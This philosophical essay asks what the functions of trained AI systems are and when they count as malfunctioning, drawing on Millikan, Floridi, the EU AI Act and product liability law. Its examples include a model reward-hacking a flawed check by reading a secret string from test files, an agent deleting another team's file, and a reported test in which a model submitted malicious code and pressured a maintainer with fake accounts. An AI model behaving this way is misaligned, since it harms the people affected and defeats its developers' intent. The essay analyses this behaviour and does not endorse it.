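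Ratti distinguishes an AI system's tasks from its goals. Predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan is a task, while approving mortgages is a goal, and the goal generally lies outside the machine learning system. The distinction suggests comparing a language model to a component, such as a kettle's heating element. A developer who builds a mortgage program on the model treats it this way, and the model's function can then be simply to generate text from a prompt, whatever the final user wants. The comparison is weaker when people use the model directly, because people do not use a heating element on its own.

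*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) goes further and argues that an artifact can exist without any author's intention behind it. On this view, how people use an artifact is the ultimate criterion of what kind of thing it is, and the conditions of its creation are ultimately irrelevant. This suits chatbots better than kettles, but it has trouble with a model on the day of its release, when nobody outside the company has used it but its makers can already justifiably say that it is for writing programs or answering questions. Even if the view were right, it wouldn't threaten the derivation claim, because use also depends on human purposes.

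### Purposes on paper

If a maker's purposes are unclear, a government can require the maker to write them down. The European Union's AI Act, quoted by Ferrario, defines a system's "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (the company responsible for the system). The definition includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its documentation.

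Many systems fall into the Act's high-risk category because their stated intended purpose appears on a list that includes border control, education and law enforcement. The provider of such a system will have to show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. If a later change that the original assessment didn't foresee alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance, the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

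This is close to Vermaas's Fiat account, on which an artifact has whatever technical function engineers decide on and record. The Act uses a written statement to settle which of a company's many intentions count, which is useful for the products of large teams. The statement doesn't change if training goes wrong, so an agent sold for collecting coins would still have that as its intended purpose, whatever it had learned to do.

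General-purpose models don't fit this scheme well. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, not by an intended purpose. Ferrario equates intended purpose with technical function for most high-risk systems, but says that this needs care with generative models, because a change of purpose is hard to detect if nobody stated the purpose precisely. He recommends that providers describe intended purposes in more precise and testable terms, document the social roles a system may take on, and list uses that don't comply. Such lists would help, but they probably wouldn't include the French teacher's use. The Act does allow some users to become designers, since a business that gives an existing system a new purpose, and thereby makes it high-risk, takes over the duties of a provider.

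Some developers publish much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Spec in October 2026, organized around five values: care, human agency, honesty and transparency, the minimization of harm, and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Anthropic has a similar document, called a constitution, which it wrote mainly for its Claude models to read.

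It isn't obvious what kind of text the Model Spec is, but part of it comes close to stating a function. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and explains it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. This is the same kind of function as the taxi's, since the maker intends the product to serve purposes that other people supply. The other values mostly limit how the model should do this. Makers and buyers reasonably want an assistant to be honest, as they want a dishwasher to be quiet, but honesty isn't the assistant's function.

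OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. Vermaas and Houkes made a similar distinction for the laser-guided saw, whose designer wanted to prove her skill without making that a function of the saw. The saw could not pursue its designer's goal itself, as a trained model might.

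Other parts of the Spec resemble a use plan because they describe what people can do with a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, allowed users and developers to fully customize a model's behavior within set limits. Such rules divide the designer's role among several people. They aren't a complete use plan, though, since most of the Spec describes what the model, not its user, should do.

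The documents also instruct the system itself, and the ICE theory has no place for such instructions because condition E covers only communication between the people who design and use an artifact. The simplest way to fit such a text into the theory is to treat it as a means of production. OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets, so the Spec works partly like a mold. Unlike a mold, it can leave much of the result open, because the model has to apply general values to situations that OpenAI never described.

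Publishing a text doesn't by itself give a model a function. When OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it had already trained the models that people were using. On Neander's account, the revision couldn't change what those models were for, because OpenAI had chosen them with earlier purposes in mind. On the ICE theory, the revision could give people a new plan for using the same models, but only for behavior that OpenAI had good grounds to expect from them.

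### How much of each theory survives

Neander's condition holds for every system discussed here only because it places no requirements on the system. Thomasson's condition fails for the CoinRun agent if being a coin-collector means going for coins, and whether language models meet it depends on how much success is enough. The theories therefore conflict on whether the agent is a coin-collector at all, and under either one, users have little reason to rely on the agent.

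The ICE theory gives more useful answers. Condition I still holds for a developer who believes in the system, though a belief about what the system can do is no longer a good guide to what it will do. Condition C weakens most, because tests support ascribing a function only in a limited range of situations, and nobody can yet use knowledge of the system's structure to extend that support to the rest. Condition E holds for the games company. For a general-purpose model, it fails if only the maker counts as a designer but is easily met if users count too.

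The derivation claim still holds on all these theories, but makers have less authority over the functions of trained systems than over those of kettles. The company's agent acquired the function of running to the end of the level only when someone made a plan that relied on it. The French teacher gave a chatbot a function that its maker didn't know about. In both cases, after the system was trained, a person found a purpose for something it could already do.

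## Whether training itself gives a system functions

On the theories of Neander, Thomasson, and Houkes and Vermaas, something a system learned by itself becomes one of its functions only when a person has a use for it. Selection theories don't require anyone to have a use for it. Hearts acquired the function of pumping blood without anyone wanting them to, and several philosophers argue that training shapes a network much as natural selection shaped hearts.

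The argument that training itself gives a system functions has two premises. The first is selection theorists' claim that a feature's function is the effect for which it was kept. The second is that training keeps the internal values that have certain effects and alters those that don't. The conclusion is that a finished network's internal values have functions, which depend on what training rewarded, regardless of what the developers intended.

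### What training selects

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, lists what natural selection and learning have in common. Each needs something whose features can change, an environment, inputs from it, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features last. The table applies his list to toads, which evolved to snap at flies, and to the CoinRun agent, which learned to run past the coin.

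| Part of the process | Toads | The CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | One network |
| Environment | Places where flies live | 100,000 game levels |
| Input | A small dark shape moving past | An image from the game |
| Output | A snap of the tongue | A move |
| Feedback | How many offspring a toad leaves | 10 points for the coin |

Selection changes the toads' inherited traits and the network's internal values. In training, the reward and the algorithm together do the selecting.

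It is less clear how to describe the selected effect. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the function of a particular configuration of internal values is its role in minimizing the loss, the number that measures a model's errors. Taken alone, this is too general, because every configuration in every network would have the same function, just as every organ could be said to be for leaving offspring. Hearts do help animals leave offspring, but they do it by pumping blood, and biologists call pumping the heart's function.

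So one has to say how a configuration reduces the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example in reply to critics who think language models only repeat statistical patterns. A model can predict the words of a physics textbook better if it has some internal grasp of physics. Training that rewards only the right next word can therefore select for configurations that keep track of things outside the text.

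Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, make a related point about what a program's outputs mean. They imagine a bank that trains a program to approve or reject loans, using the bank's overall finances as feedback. One could say that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. If a successful human adviser gave the same answer when asked what he looked for in an application, the bank would feel that he was holding something back. He must look for some other property, and he looks for it *because* loans that have it help the bank. In the same way, the fact that a rule earns reward explains why the CoinRun agent has it, but doesn't identify the rule.

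### One network instead of many

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, while the usual training algorithm, gradient descent, works on one network. It runs some examples through the network, measures the loss *L*, and works out how the loss would change if each internal value were slightly higher or lower. It then moves all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply:

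*s*<sub>new</sub> = *s* − η∇*L*

Here *s* stands for all the internal values, ∇*L* for the slope of the loss, and η for the step size. No toad has ever changed in this way during its life, as the result of a calculation that longer legs would help it.

Gradient descent differs from natural selection in that its changes aren't random and it has no rivals to choose among. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes it as a kind of cumulative selection but records the objection that the gradient biases the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein call this bias the crucial difference from natural selection, but think it doesn't matter because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right that the variation needn't be random, since toolmakers don't vary their hammers at random and hammers still get functions from being copied.

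The lack of rivals is a harder problem. A sculptor who chips at a block until it looks like a horse hasn't selected one statue from among many. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the rivals are inside the network. Training starts from many random internal values, and gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. This makes training look more like selection, but gradient descent also changes the patterns, so a pattern in the finished network may not have been among the original ones.

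Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, find a closer match in reinforcement learning. In a simple version, a learner chooses responses at random, with chances that depend on each response's weight, and a successful response gains weight. If there are two possible responses, each with a weight of 1, and a success adds 1, then one success raises the learner's chance of choosing that response from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if a population has one animal of each of two types and the successful animal has one offspring, two of the three animals are now of the successful type. The arithmetic is the same, so one can treat a single learner as a population of competing responses.

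This answers the objection for reinforcement learning but not for all training. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in existing text, and the feedback is the word that came next. The algorithm can make that word more likely without the model first producing it.

A more general reply is that functions don't have to come from selection among rivals. Butlin adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that natural selection and learning from feedback are separate sources of functions. In both, a feature lasts because of what it does, and both build complex systems that reliably bring about certain results. Shea doesn't say that everything that lasts because of its effects has a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, but the leak isn't for poisoning people.

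Shea's reply seems good enough for the argument, though it broadens the theory. Millikan defines direct functions in terms of copying, and training doesn't make copies. Developers copy a finished network when they release it, but then people do the selecting, as with the airbag triggers in Longy's example, which engineers compared in the laboratory.

### Later training, later functions

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, with different feedback at each stage. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The ultimate functions are broader tasks that the model performs by predicting tokens, such as giving accurate answers.

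Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire an ultimate function through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people rank a model's answers to the same question by standards such as honesty and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for the first. Since honesty is one of the standards, they conclude that producing true statements becomes one of the model's functions.

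Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives an example of how training can determine whether an answer counts as a failure. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". If training rewarded it only for predicting text, it has succeeded, since "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word. If later training rewarded it for true answers, it has failed. Two models with these different training histories could produce the same answer through the same internal process, but only the second would have failed.

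Grzankowski and colleagues argue that functions can change, and their main example is Play-Doh. The manufacturer first sold it as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the company sold it as a toy, added colors and made molds for it, and Play-Doh became a toy. WD-40's manufacturer designed it to displace water, but many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is one, because there is little evidence that the company has altered the basic product to lubricate better. They think that language models resemble Play-Doh because developers have trained them further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes.

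The Play-Doh example is persuasive, but the verdict on WD-40 is doubtful. If people buy WD-40 mainly to loosen hinges, and the company keeps making it because they buy it, then loosening hinges explains why new cans exist. On a theory like Millikan's, that is enough for a direct function, even if nobody has changed the formula. Requiring changes to the product also has the awkward result that, however many schools adopt the French teacher's instructions for a chatbot, examining students won't be one of the chatbot's functions until somebody trains it to do that better.

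Earlier training can still affect a model after its function has changed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compare this to back pain, which people get partly because their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It got 51% of the answers right when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding method is the same in both cases. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should see such a model as a next-word predictor that people are using for other tasks. Their results are good evidence that predicting text explains the model's structure. But they don't show that predicting text is still the model's function, just as the history of the human spine doesn't make walking on four legs its function today.

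### Functions without goals

Butlin thinks that training gives functions to the parts of both a spam filter and the CoinRun agent, but gives goals only to the agent. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action, on which a system acts only if it has learned to produce a certain output when it is in a certain internal state, and has learned this partly because that state correlates with something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition.

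According to Butlin, training gives functions to AlexNet too, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. But AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and no output affects which input comes next. Spam filters usually learn this way too.

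In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and the feedback is only a number. An action may be worth taking because of what it makes possible later. One common method, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of all the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

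*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward that the action earned at once, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a game character jumps over a monster and lands beside a coin worth 10 points. The jump earns nothing by itself, so *R* is 0. If the learner's estimate for taking the coin is 10, its estimate for the jump is still 0, and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the jump goes up. Next time, the learner is more likely to jump, and it will do so because jumping leads to the coin.

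For Butlin, a system has goals if it produces outputs because a learning process of this kind favored them for their contribution to later reward. It still has goals after training stops, since its history still explains what it does. Butlin accepts the implication that if someone trained a second network by supervised learning to copy every move of the CoinRun agent, the copy would behave identically but have no goals.

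His account also gives the agent a different goal from the one its behavior suggests, which is going right. Training favored the agent's moves because they earned reward, and only coins earned any. To know what training selected the agent to do, we have to decide between these descriptions.

### Flies or small dark things

During training, reaching the coin and going right were equally correlated with the reward. If a function is whatever effect correlated with being kept, the training record doesn't determine which of the two is the agent's function.

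Philosophers know this problem from an older dispute about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are nearly always flies. Jerry Fodor objected that if all and only the flies around a frog are small, dark, flying things, then evolution can't have favored detecting one over the other, and a theory that relies on evolution can't determine what the frog's detector is for.

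Shea answers that one description explains the habit better than the other. According to Williams, Shea holds that the habit of snapping lasted because the small dark things were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were small and dark. If they had been specks of soot, the frogs would have starved. So the frog is supposed to catch food, and it fails when it swallows a speck of soot.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that, for Neander, a toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because its function is to occur in response to such things. Having this state was useful to toads because it helped them catch flies.

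CoinRun is easier than the frog's case in one respect, because the game's program shows what earned the points. The agent got them for touching the coin, and would still have done so if the developers had moved the coin during training. On Shea's solution, the agent therefore has the function of reaching coins, whatever it does in the test levels. Neander's solution suggests that the network's tendency to go right has the function of moving the agent right, although she was writing about animal perception, not movement.

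These answers don't have to conflict. A heart contracts, which pumps blood, which carries oxygen around the body, and one can call each of these its function. The habit of going right may likewise have the function of moving the character right in order to reach the coin. Going right is then a function that no developer chose, but it is a means to the one they did choose. Touching the wall at the end of the level neither earned points nor helped the agent to earn them, so it is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat.

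When a goal misgeneralizes, selection doesn't support treating the system's new goal as its function. Training favored moving right only because it led to coins. On the coin levels, selection and intention theories assign the agent the same main function, collecting the coin, and both count running past the coin as a departure from that function.

Cappelen and Dever describe a similar gap between what training rewards and what a network learns. A network trained to recognize photographs of stop signs learns some property that most of the stop-sign pictures have and most of the others lack, but that property may be too complicated for anyone to understand. A few bits of colored tape on a sign can then make the network misclassify it, though they wouldn't fool a person. Two networks trained on the same photographs may sort some new ones differently, in which case they must be using different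 properties. Yet training rewarded both for picking out stop signs, so they have the same function.

A flawed reward complicates the argument from selection. Human raters can reward only answers that *seem* true to them, so they reward false answers that are convincing and may not reward true ones that sound unlikely. One could conclude, against Coelho Mollo and Millière, that feedback from raters selects for convincing answers. A defender could reply that the function is still to give true answers, because the raters prefer these answers believing them to be true, just as the useless baldness lotions were still for growing hair.

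That reply isn't available if a program does the grading. Suppose developers trained a model with a check like the one in Kouremetis's hacking tasks, which accepts the secret string from any source, and the model learned to find the string in the test's own files. The check has no beliefs about what is true or honest. Producing the string was the effect that earned the reward, and looking it up worked as well as breaking into the system. On a selection theory, the model's function is then to produce the string by any means that works, which isn't what the developers wanted.

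### Who chose the selector

Unlike natural selection, training is designed by people for a purpose. Butlin notes that every way of learning originates in either natural selection or the design of artifacts by intelligent agents, and therefore has functions itself. Developers choose the data, write the reward and decide when to stop. They can also discard the result and start again, as NASA's engineers did when the requirements for their antenna changed. So even if training gives a system its functions, those functions may derive indirectly from human purposes, because people choose what training favors.

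Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of the kind of purpose that determines what an AI system's states mean: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system itself, and the combination of the system and the people who use it. They don't choose among these, but suggest preferring whichever gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. If a system depends on its developers to keep it running, the second source may not be independent of the first, because the system survives by satisfying them.

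They also describe a harder case, in which the program can change its own scoring rule. Its programmers then need another rule for judging how well it chooses scoring rules, and they could let the program change that one too. With each step, the programmers know less about what the program is looking for. People still chose the top rule, but we can infer little about the lower rules from that choice.

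"People chose the selector" can mean that human purposes *caused* a system's functions or that they *settled* what those functions are. The derivation claim requires the second. Suppose one company sincerely wants a model that breaks into systems honestly and another wants one that finds leaked answers, but both train with the same data and the same check and get identical models. If the check alone determines a model's function, the two models have the same function, and the companies' different purposes mattered only because they led to the choice of that check.

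Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions helps to describe the conflict. If feedback in training can play the role that copying plays in her theory, a trained system's direct function is the effect that training favored. Its derived function comes from whatever produced it, as with the chameleon's new shade of brown. Here the producer is a company that set up the training process to carry out its intention. The table compares the two functions in four cases.

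| System | What earned a high score | Direct function | Derived function |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's antenna | Meeting the radio requirements | Sending and receiving signals | Sending and receiving signals |
| The games company's CoinRun agent | Touching the coin | Reaching coins, with going right as a means | Collecting coins |
| A chatbot trained on raters' preferences | Answers that the raters preferred | Giving true answers, or only convincing ones | Giving true answers |
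| A hacking model trained with a flawed check | Producing the secret string | Producing the string by any means | Breaking into systems |

The antenna's two functions agree because its fitness function expressed what people wanted. The CoinRun agent's two functions also agree, even though the agent learned to do something else. The two functions clearly conflict only in the last case, because the developers wrote a check that didn't express their purpose.

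A defender of the derivation claim can say that the check is an artifact too. The developers made it to detect honest solutions, and it does that badly. In the chameleon example, if the color-changing mechanism goes wrong and turns the animal bright green on brown earth, the green is still supposed to match the earth. In the same way, a model that looks up the string is still supposed to break into the system. That seems right about what the developers can expect from the model. But it doesn't remove the direct function, because on Millikan's theory an item can have both a direct and a derived function, as a traditional hammer does. The hammer's two functions coincide, but when the hacking model copies the string from a file, it performs its direct function and fails at its derived one.

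## Whether pursuing an unintended objective is a malfunction

A hacking model that copies the secret string from a file isn't doing what its developers wanted, although it is doing what training rewarded. The games company's agent also fails to do what its makers wanted when it runs past the coin. Neither system has a broken part, though people might call either one broken. Philosophers have mostly based their accounts of malfunction on examples such as bulbs, pens and ovens.

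### Worn out, badly designed or misused

A worn-out light bulb is the simplest case, because its function is still to give light but it can't. The ICE theory needs an adjustment to cover it, because condition I requires a belief that the bulb can give light, and nobody who knows the bulb is burnt out believes that. De Ridder had already adjusted the condition for sabotaged objects. For ordinary wear, he adds, it is enough to know that the object used to have the capacity. He also mentions, as a quibble, that manufacturers apparently design bulbs to stop working after a certain number of hours, so one could say that a bulb that fails on schedule is doing what it should.

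A design that never worked is harder to classify, because no item of the type ever had the capacity to perform its function. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, discuss a ballpoint pen whose design makes it write very poorly on most paper. They wouldn't call such a pen malfunctioning, since it writes as well as anyone can expect of that model, but they would also be reluctant to say it works properly.

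Misuse is not a failure of the object. If someone props a door open with a telephone and the door swings shut, the telephone isn't defective, because it isn't a doorstop. The conditions of use matter too. Floridi and colleagues mention an anti-aircraft missile that can't hit a modern jet. This isn't a failure if its designers built it for slow aircraft. To judge whether an object has failed, we therefore need to know which situations it is meant for, and people often disagree about this with trained systems.

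Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction without using the concept of function. They distinguish proper use, which follows a society's standard plan, from rational use, which they also call *effective*. The two usually coincide, but malfunction is possible because use can be proper without being effective. If a woman follows the manual by filling her electric kettle and switching it on, and the water stays cold, her use is proper but not effective. If she had put the kettle on a campfire, her use would have been neither, and she would have no grounds for complaint.

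This explains why people have grounds for complaint when an artifact malfunctions, but it puts a burnt-out kettle in the same category as a kettle model that never boiled water. Houkes and Vermaas add that designers' mistakes can undermine both the use plan and the designers' standing as experts. A badly enough designed artifact might then lose its standard use plan, in which case it could not malfunction.

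It is also puzzling to say that a kettle *ought* to work, because a kettle has no duties. Maarten Franssen interprets such statements as claims about people's reasons. On his definition, which Floridi and colleagues quote, to call *x* a malfunctioning *K* is to say that *x* has features that give anyone who wants the result of *K*-ing a reason not to use *x* for it. For example, a burnt-out element gives anyone who wants hot water a reason not to use that kettle.

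Franssen's definition covers both worn parts and bad designs, but Floridi and colleagues find it too broad. Pollution is a reason not to drive a car, but nobody says that a car is malfunctioning because it pollutes. Counting only decisive reasons not to use an artifact would exclude pollution, but it would also exclude a horrible squealing noise, which means something is wrong with the car even if its owner keeps driving it.

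### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunctions into two kinds. One is *dysfunction*, in which an item performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of items of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it fails to start the car whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windshield wiper is ineffective, because it leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional, as long as it hits as often as other guns of the same model.

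A *misfunction* is a harmful side effect of an object that does its job. Some Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. A gas range cooked food well but scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

Floridi and colleagues treat not burning people as a constraint on how a camera should perform its function. They reject the view that the function itself is to take pictures without burning anyone, which would mean that the overheating camera fails to perform it, because the list of harms to avoid would never end. Vaesen made a similar argument about the hair-removal machine.

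They distinguish the oven from the polluting car by asking whether the harm is avoidable. Other ovens don't damage the floor, but burning gas to move a car always pollutes. They accept that people may come to see exhaust fumes as a misfunction once clean vehicles are widely available at a similar cost. A whole type of artifact misfunctions, on their definition, if three things are true:

- using items of that type typically produces a certain side effect;
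- the side effect gives people a reason not to use them; and
- there could be a comparable type with the same function but without the side effect.

This definition fits some cheating by language models better than the idea of a breakdown does. In Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store did so, but by deleting another team's file. Some models rarely cheat, so the harm is probably avoidable. Whether the agent's model misfunctions as a type then depends on whether it typically does such things, and one deletion isn't enough evidence of that.

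### Why software doesn't wear out

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classified the sources of wrong results from computers and found that "malfunction", as philosophers of artifacts use the word, covers only one type. Floridi and colleagues go further and argue that software can't dysfunction, because all copies of a program are the same and so none can be less reliable than the others. If one copy misbehaves, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in a failing memory chip or a faulty compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

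If every copy of a program misbehaves, Floridi and colleagues blame the design. Suppose a programmer wants a program to calculate *x* × *y* but accidentally writes one that calculates *x* + *y*. Floridi and colleagues judge the program by what its code computes, which is addition, and conclude that the programmer made a mistake but the program isn't malfunctioning. They treat a 2008 patch for the online game *EVE Online* the same way. The patch used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needs to start up, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so there were no normal copies for comparison.

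Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole program can misfunction in a loose sense. For example, a word processor might restart whenever someone types in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival with the same features does not. The first program then has an avoidable, harmful side effect. But they doubt that even this is a genuine misfunction, since it always results from someone's error in the design or the specification.

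De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument makes two assumptions that don't fit current practice. It assumes that software engineers completely control what a machine does, but software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. It also assumes that a program is self-contained, although many people are now involved in creating and running it. A device can therefore perform badly without either a hardware failure or a design error. De Haas and Houkes also object that the argument would make software engineers answerable for much more than the makers of other artifacts. In their view, questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it often have no single, clear answer.

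### Does this apply to trained models?

Floridi and colleagues describe making a program as a series of steps, from the specification to the physical machine. The table compares these steps for the multiplication program and the CoinRun agent.

| Step | Multiplication program | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Multiply two numbers | Collect the coin |
| Inputs and outputs | Two numbers in, one number out | A game image in, a move out |
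| Procedure | The programmer chooses it | Training produces it |
| Code | The programmer writes it | Developers write the code that runs the network, and training sets the internal values |
| Machine | Any suitable computer | Any suitable computer |

Part of their argument applies unchanged to trained models. A finished network can be stored as a file, and every copy of the file is the same, so replacing one copy of the agent with another would be pointless. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may cheat in one run and not in the next, but all its copies have the same tendency to cheat.

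The claim that failures are design errors is less convincing for a network, because nobody designed its procedure. The multiplication program has a plus sign where the programmer should have typed a multiplication sign. The company can trace the agent's tendency to go right to its training levels, but nobody typed that instruction, and no line of the agent's code departs from what the company asked for.

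Judging a network by what it actually computes is also risky because it rules out malfunction, an objection Kroes and Meijers made to Baird. Floridi and colleagues can compare the addition program with what the programmer wanted, but the developers of a large model usually have no complete statement of what it should do, so there are fewer requirements it could violate.

An incomplete specification can still be enough to show that a system has failed. The games company never wrote down that the agent should collect coins in the middle of a level, but a buyer who sees it run past one has no doubt that something is wrong. Gaps in the specification matter more in cases like the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, where neither choice is a failure unless somebody has decided which one the agent was meant to find.

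Some trained systems can dysfunction even on Floridi and colleagues' definition. If retraining had made Ferrario's hospital program less accurate than the copies in other hospitals, it would have been less reliable than other items of its type, like the starter motor with missing teeth. Continued learning can thus degrade one copy of a program, much as wear degrades a motor.

### Classifying the CoinRun agent

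To classify the games company's agent, one can go through the possible sources of failure in turn.

1. **Broken parts.** The network is intact, and every copy of it runs past the coin. The agent is not like a worn-out bulb.
2. **Mistakes in training.** The algorithm ran as the developers wrote it, and only coins earned points. There is no equivalent of the misplaced plus sign.
3. **Lost skill.** The agent still jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters. Neander wrote that a part of an organism malfunctions when it *cannot* do what it was selected for, and the agent is able to reach a coin in the middle of a level. Preston's wording is more helpful. She writes that calling something well-functioning implies "a justified expectation of capacity or disposition". The agent has the capacity to fetch the coin, but it isn't disposed to do so.
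4. **Conditions of use.** If the company sold the agent only for levels with the coin at the end, any other level is like the modern jet for the missile built for slow aircraft. If the company sold it for all levels, players who use it as instructed will sometimes get no coin.

Suppose the company sold the agent for all levels. The agent is then malfunctioning on Houkes and Vermaas's account, because proper use isn't effective. It is also malfunctioning on Franssen's, because its tendency to go right gives players who want coins a reason to use something else. But both accounts also count a burnt-out kettle as malfunctioning, so they don't help an engineer decide what to fix.

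"Design error" is more informative because it points to the training levels, where the company could have moved the coin. But "error" suggests carelessness. A company that trained its agent before anyone had studied goal misgeneralization might have taken every reasonable precaution and still produced a flawed design. Similarly, a competent engineer can build a bridge that fails for a reason nobody yet understands.

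A third verdict is that the agent succeeds at something else, since it skillfully runs to the end of the level. One can defend this verdict with Floridi and colleagues' reasoning about the multiplication program, which works perfectly as an adding program. The verdict correctly describes the agent's effective objective, but it doesn't show that reaching the end is the agent's function. On both intention and selection theories, the agent's function is to collect coins. The verdict is more plausible for the model trained with a flawed hacking check, because on a selection theory one of that model's functions is to produce the string by any means.

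"Design error" seems the best diagnosis for the agent, though a player can still reasonably complain that it doesn't work. Floridi and colleagues point out that makers have to recall a badly designed type, not merely repair it, so the company would need to retrain the agent and replace every copy.

### Defects in product liability law

Courts in the European Union will soon apply a different standard to software under *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the rules on liability for defective products. The Directive defines a defect by the safety that people may expect, taking into account a product's ability to keep learning. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it covers AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault.

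An agent that runs past coins is disappointing but not unsafe, so it wouldn't be defective in this sense. If it deleted the player's family photographs, it might be defective even if it collected every coin. The legal test is therefore more like misfunction than dysfunction, although some dysfunctions are also dangerous, as when an airbag doesn't open.

Because liability doesn't depend on fault, the company couldn't defend itself just by showing that training ran as written. It could try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The law firm Reed Smith calls this the development risk defense in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and reports that Germany keeps it while Finland will continue to exclude it. The defense would be weak for a CoinRun-style failure, because researchers described such failures in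 2022 and a developer can check for them by moving the coin. It might be stronger for a model that behaves well only during tests.

Injured people also have trouble proving their case, since they can't determine a network's objective from its internal values. Under the Directive, courts can presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

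The rule about learning prevents a manufacturer from escaping liability by saying that its product was safe on the day of sale and learned the dangerous behavior later. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software.

The Directive doesn't cover every harm from a wrong objective. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. A customer whose agent loses money on bad trades would need another basis for a claim, such as a contract or a warranty, which the Directive leaves to national law.

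Member states must bring their laws into line by December 9, 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while another twelve states had drafts. Januschewsky reports that as of December 4 the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament.

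The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new AI liability law, while centre-right members argue that Europe needs less regulation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk".

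### The words developers use

Developers often describe their models' failures in terms that nobody would use for a simple device such as a phone charger. In July 2026, during a hacking test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports "unsanctioned actions", meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the test, in nine of the 43 runs.

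Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, used the same phrase but described one of the causes in words closer to an engineer's. AISI (2026) investigated "failures of model alignment" and explained alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting its limits. Floridi and colleagues also use reliability as one of their two standards for judging an ordinary starter motor or wiper.

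Other reports combine the two vocabularies. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment failures" for cases in which models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. When the sabotage is skillful, this description covers both the model's success as a saboteur and its failure as a programming assistant.

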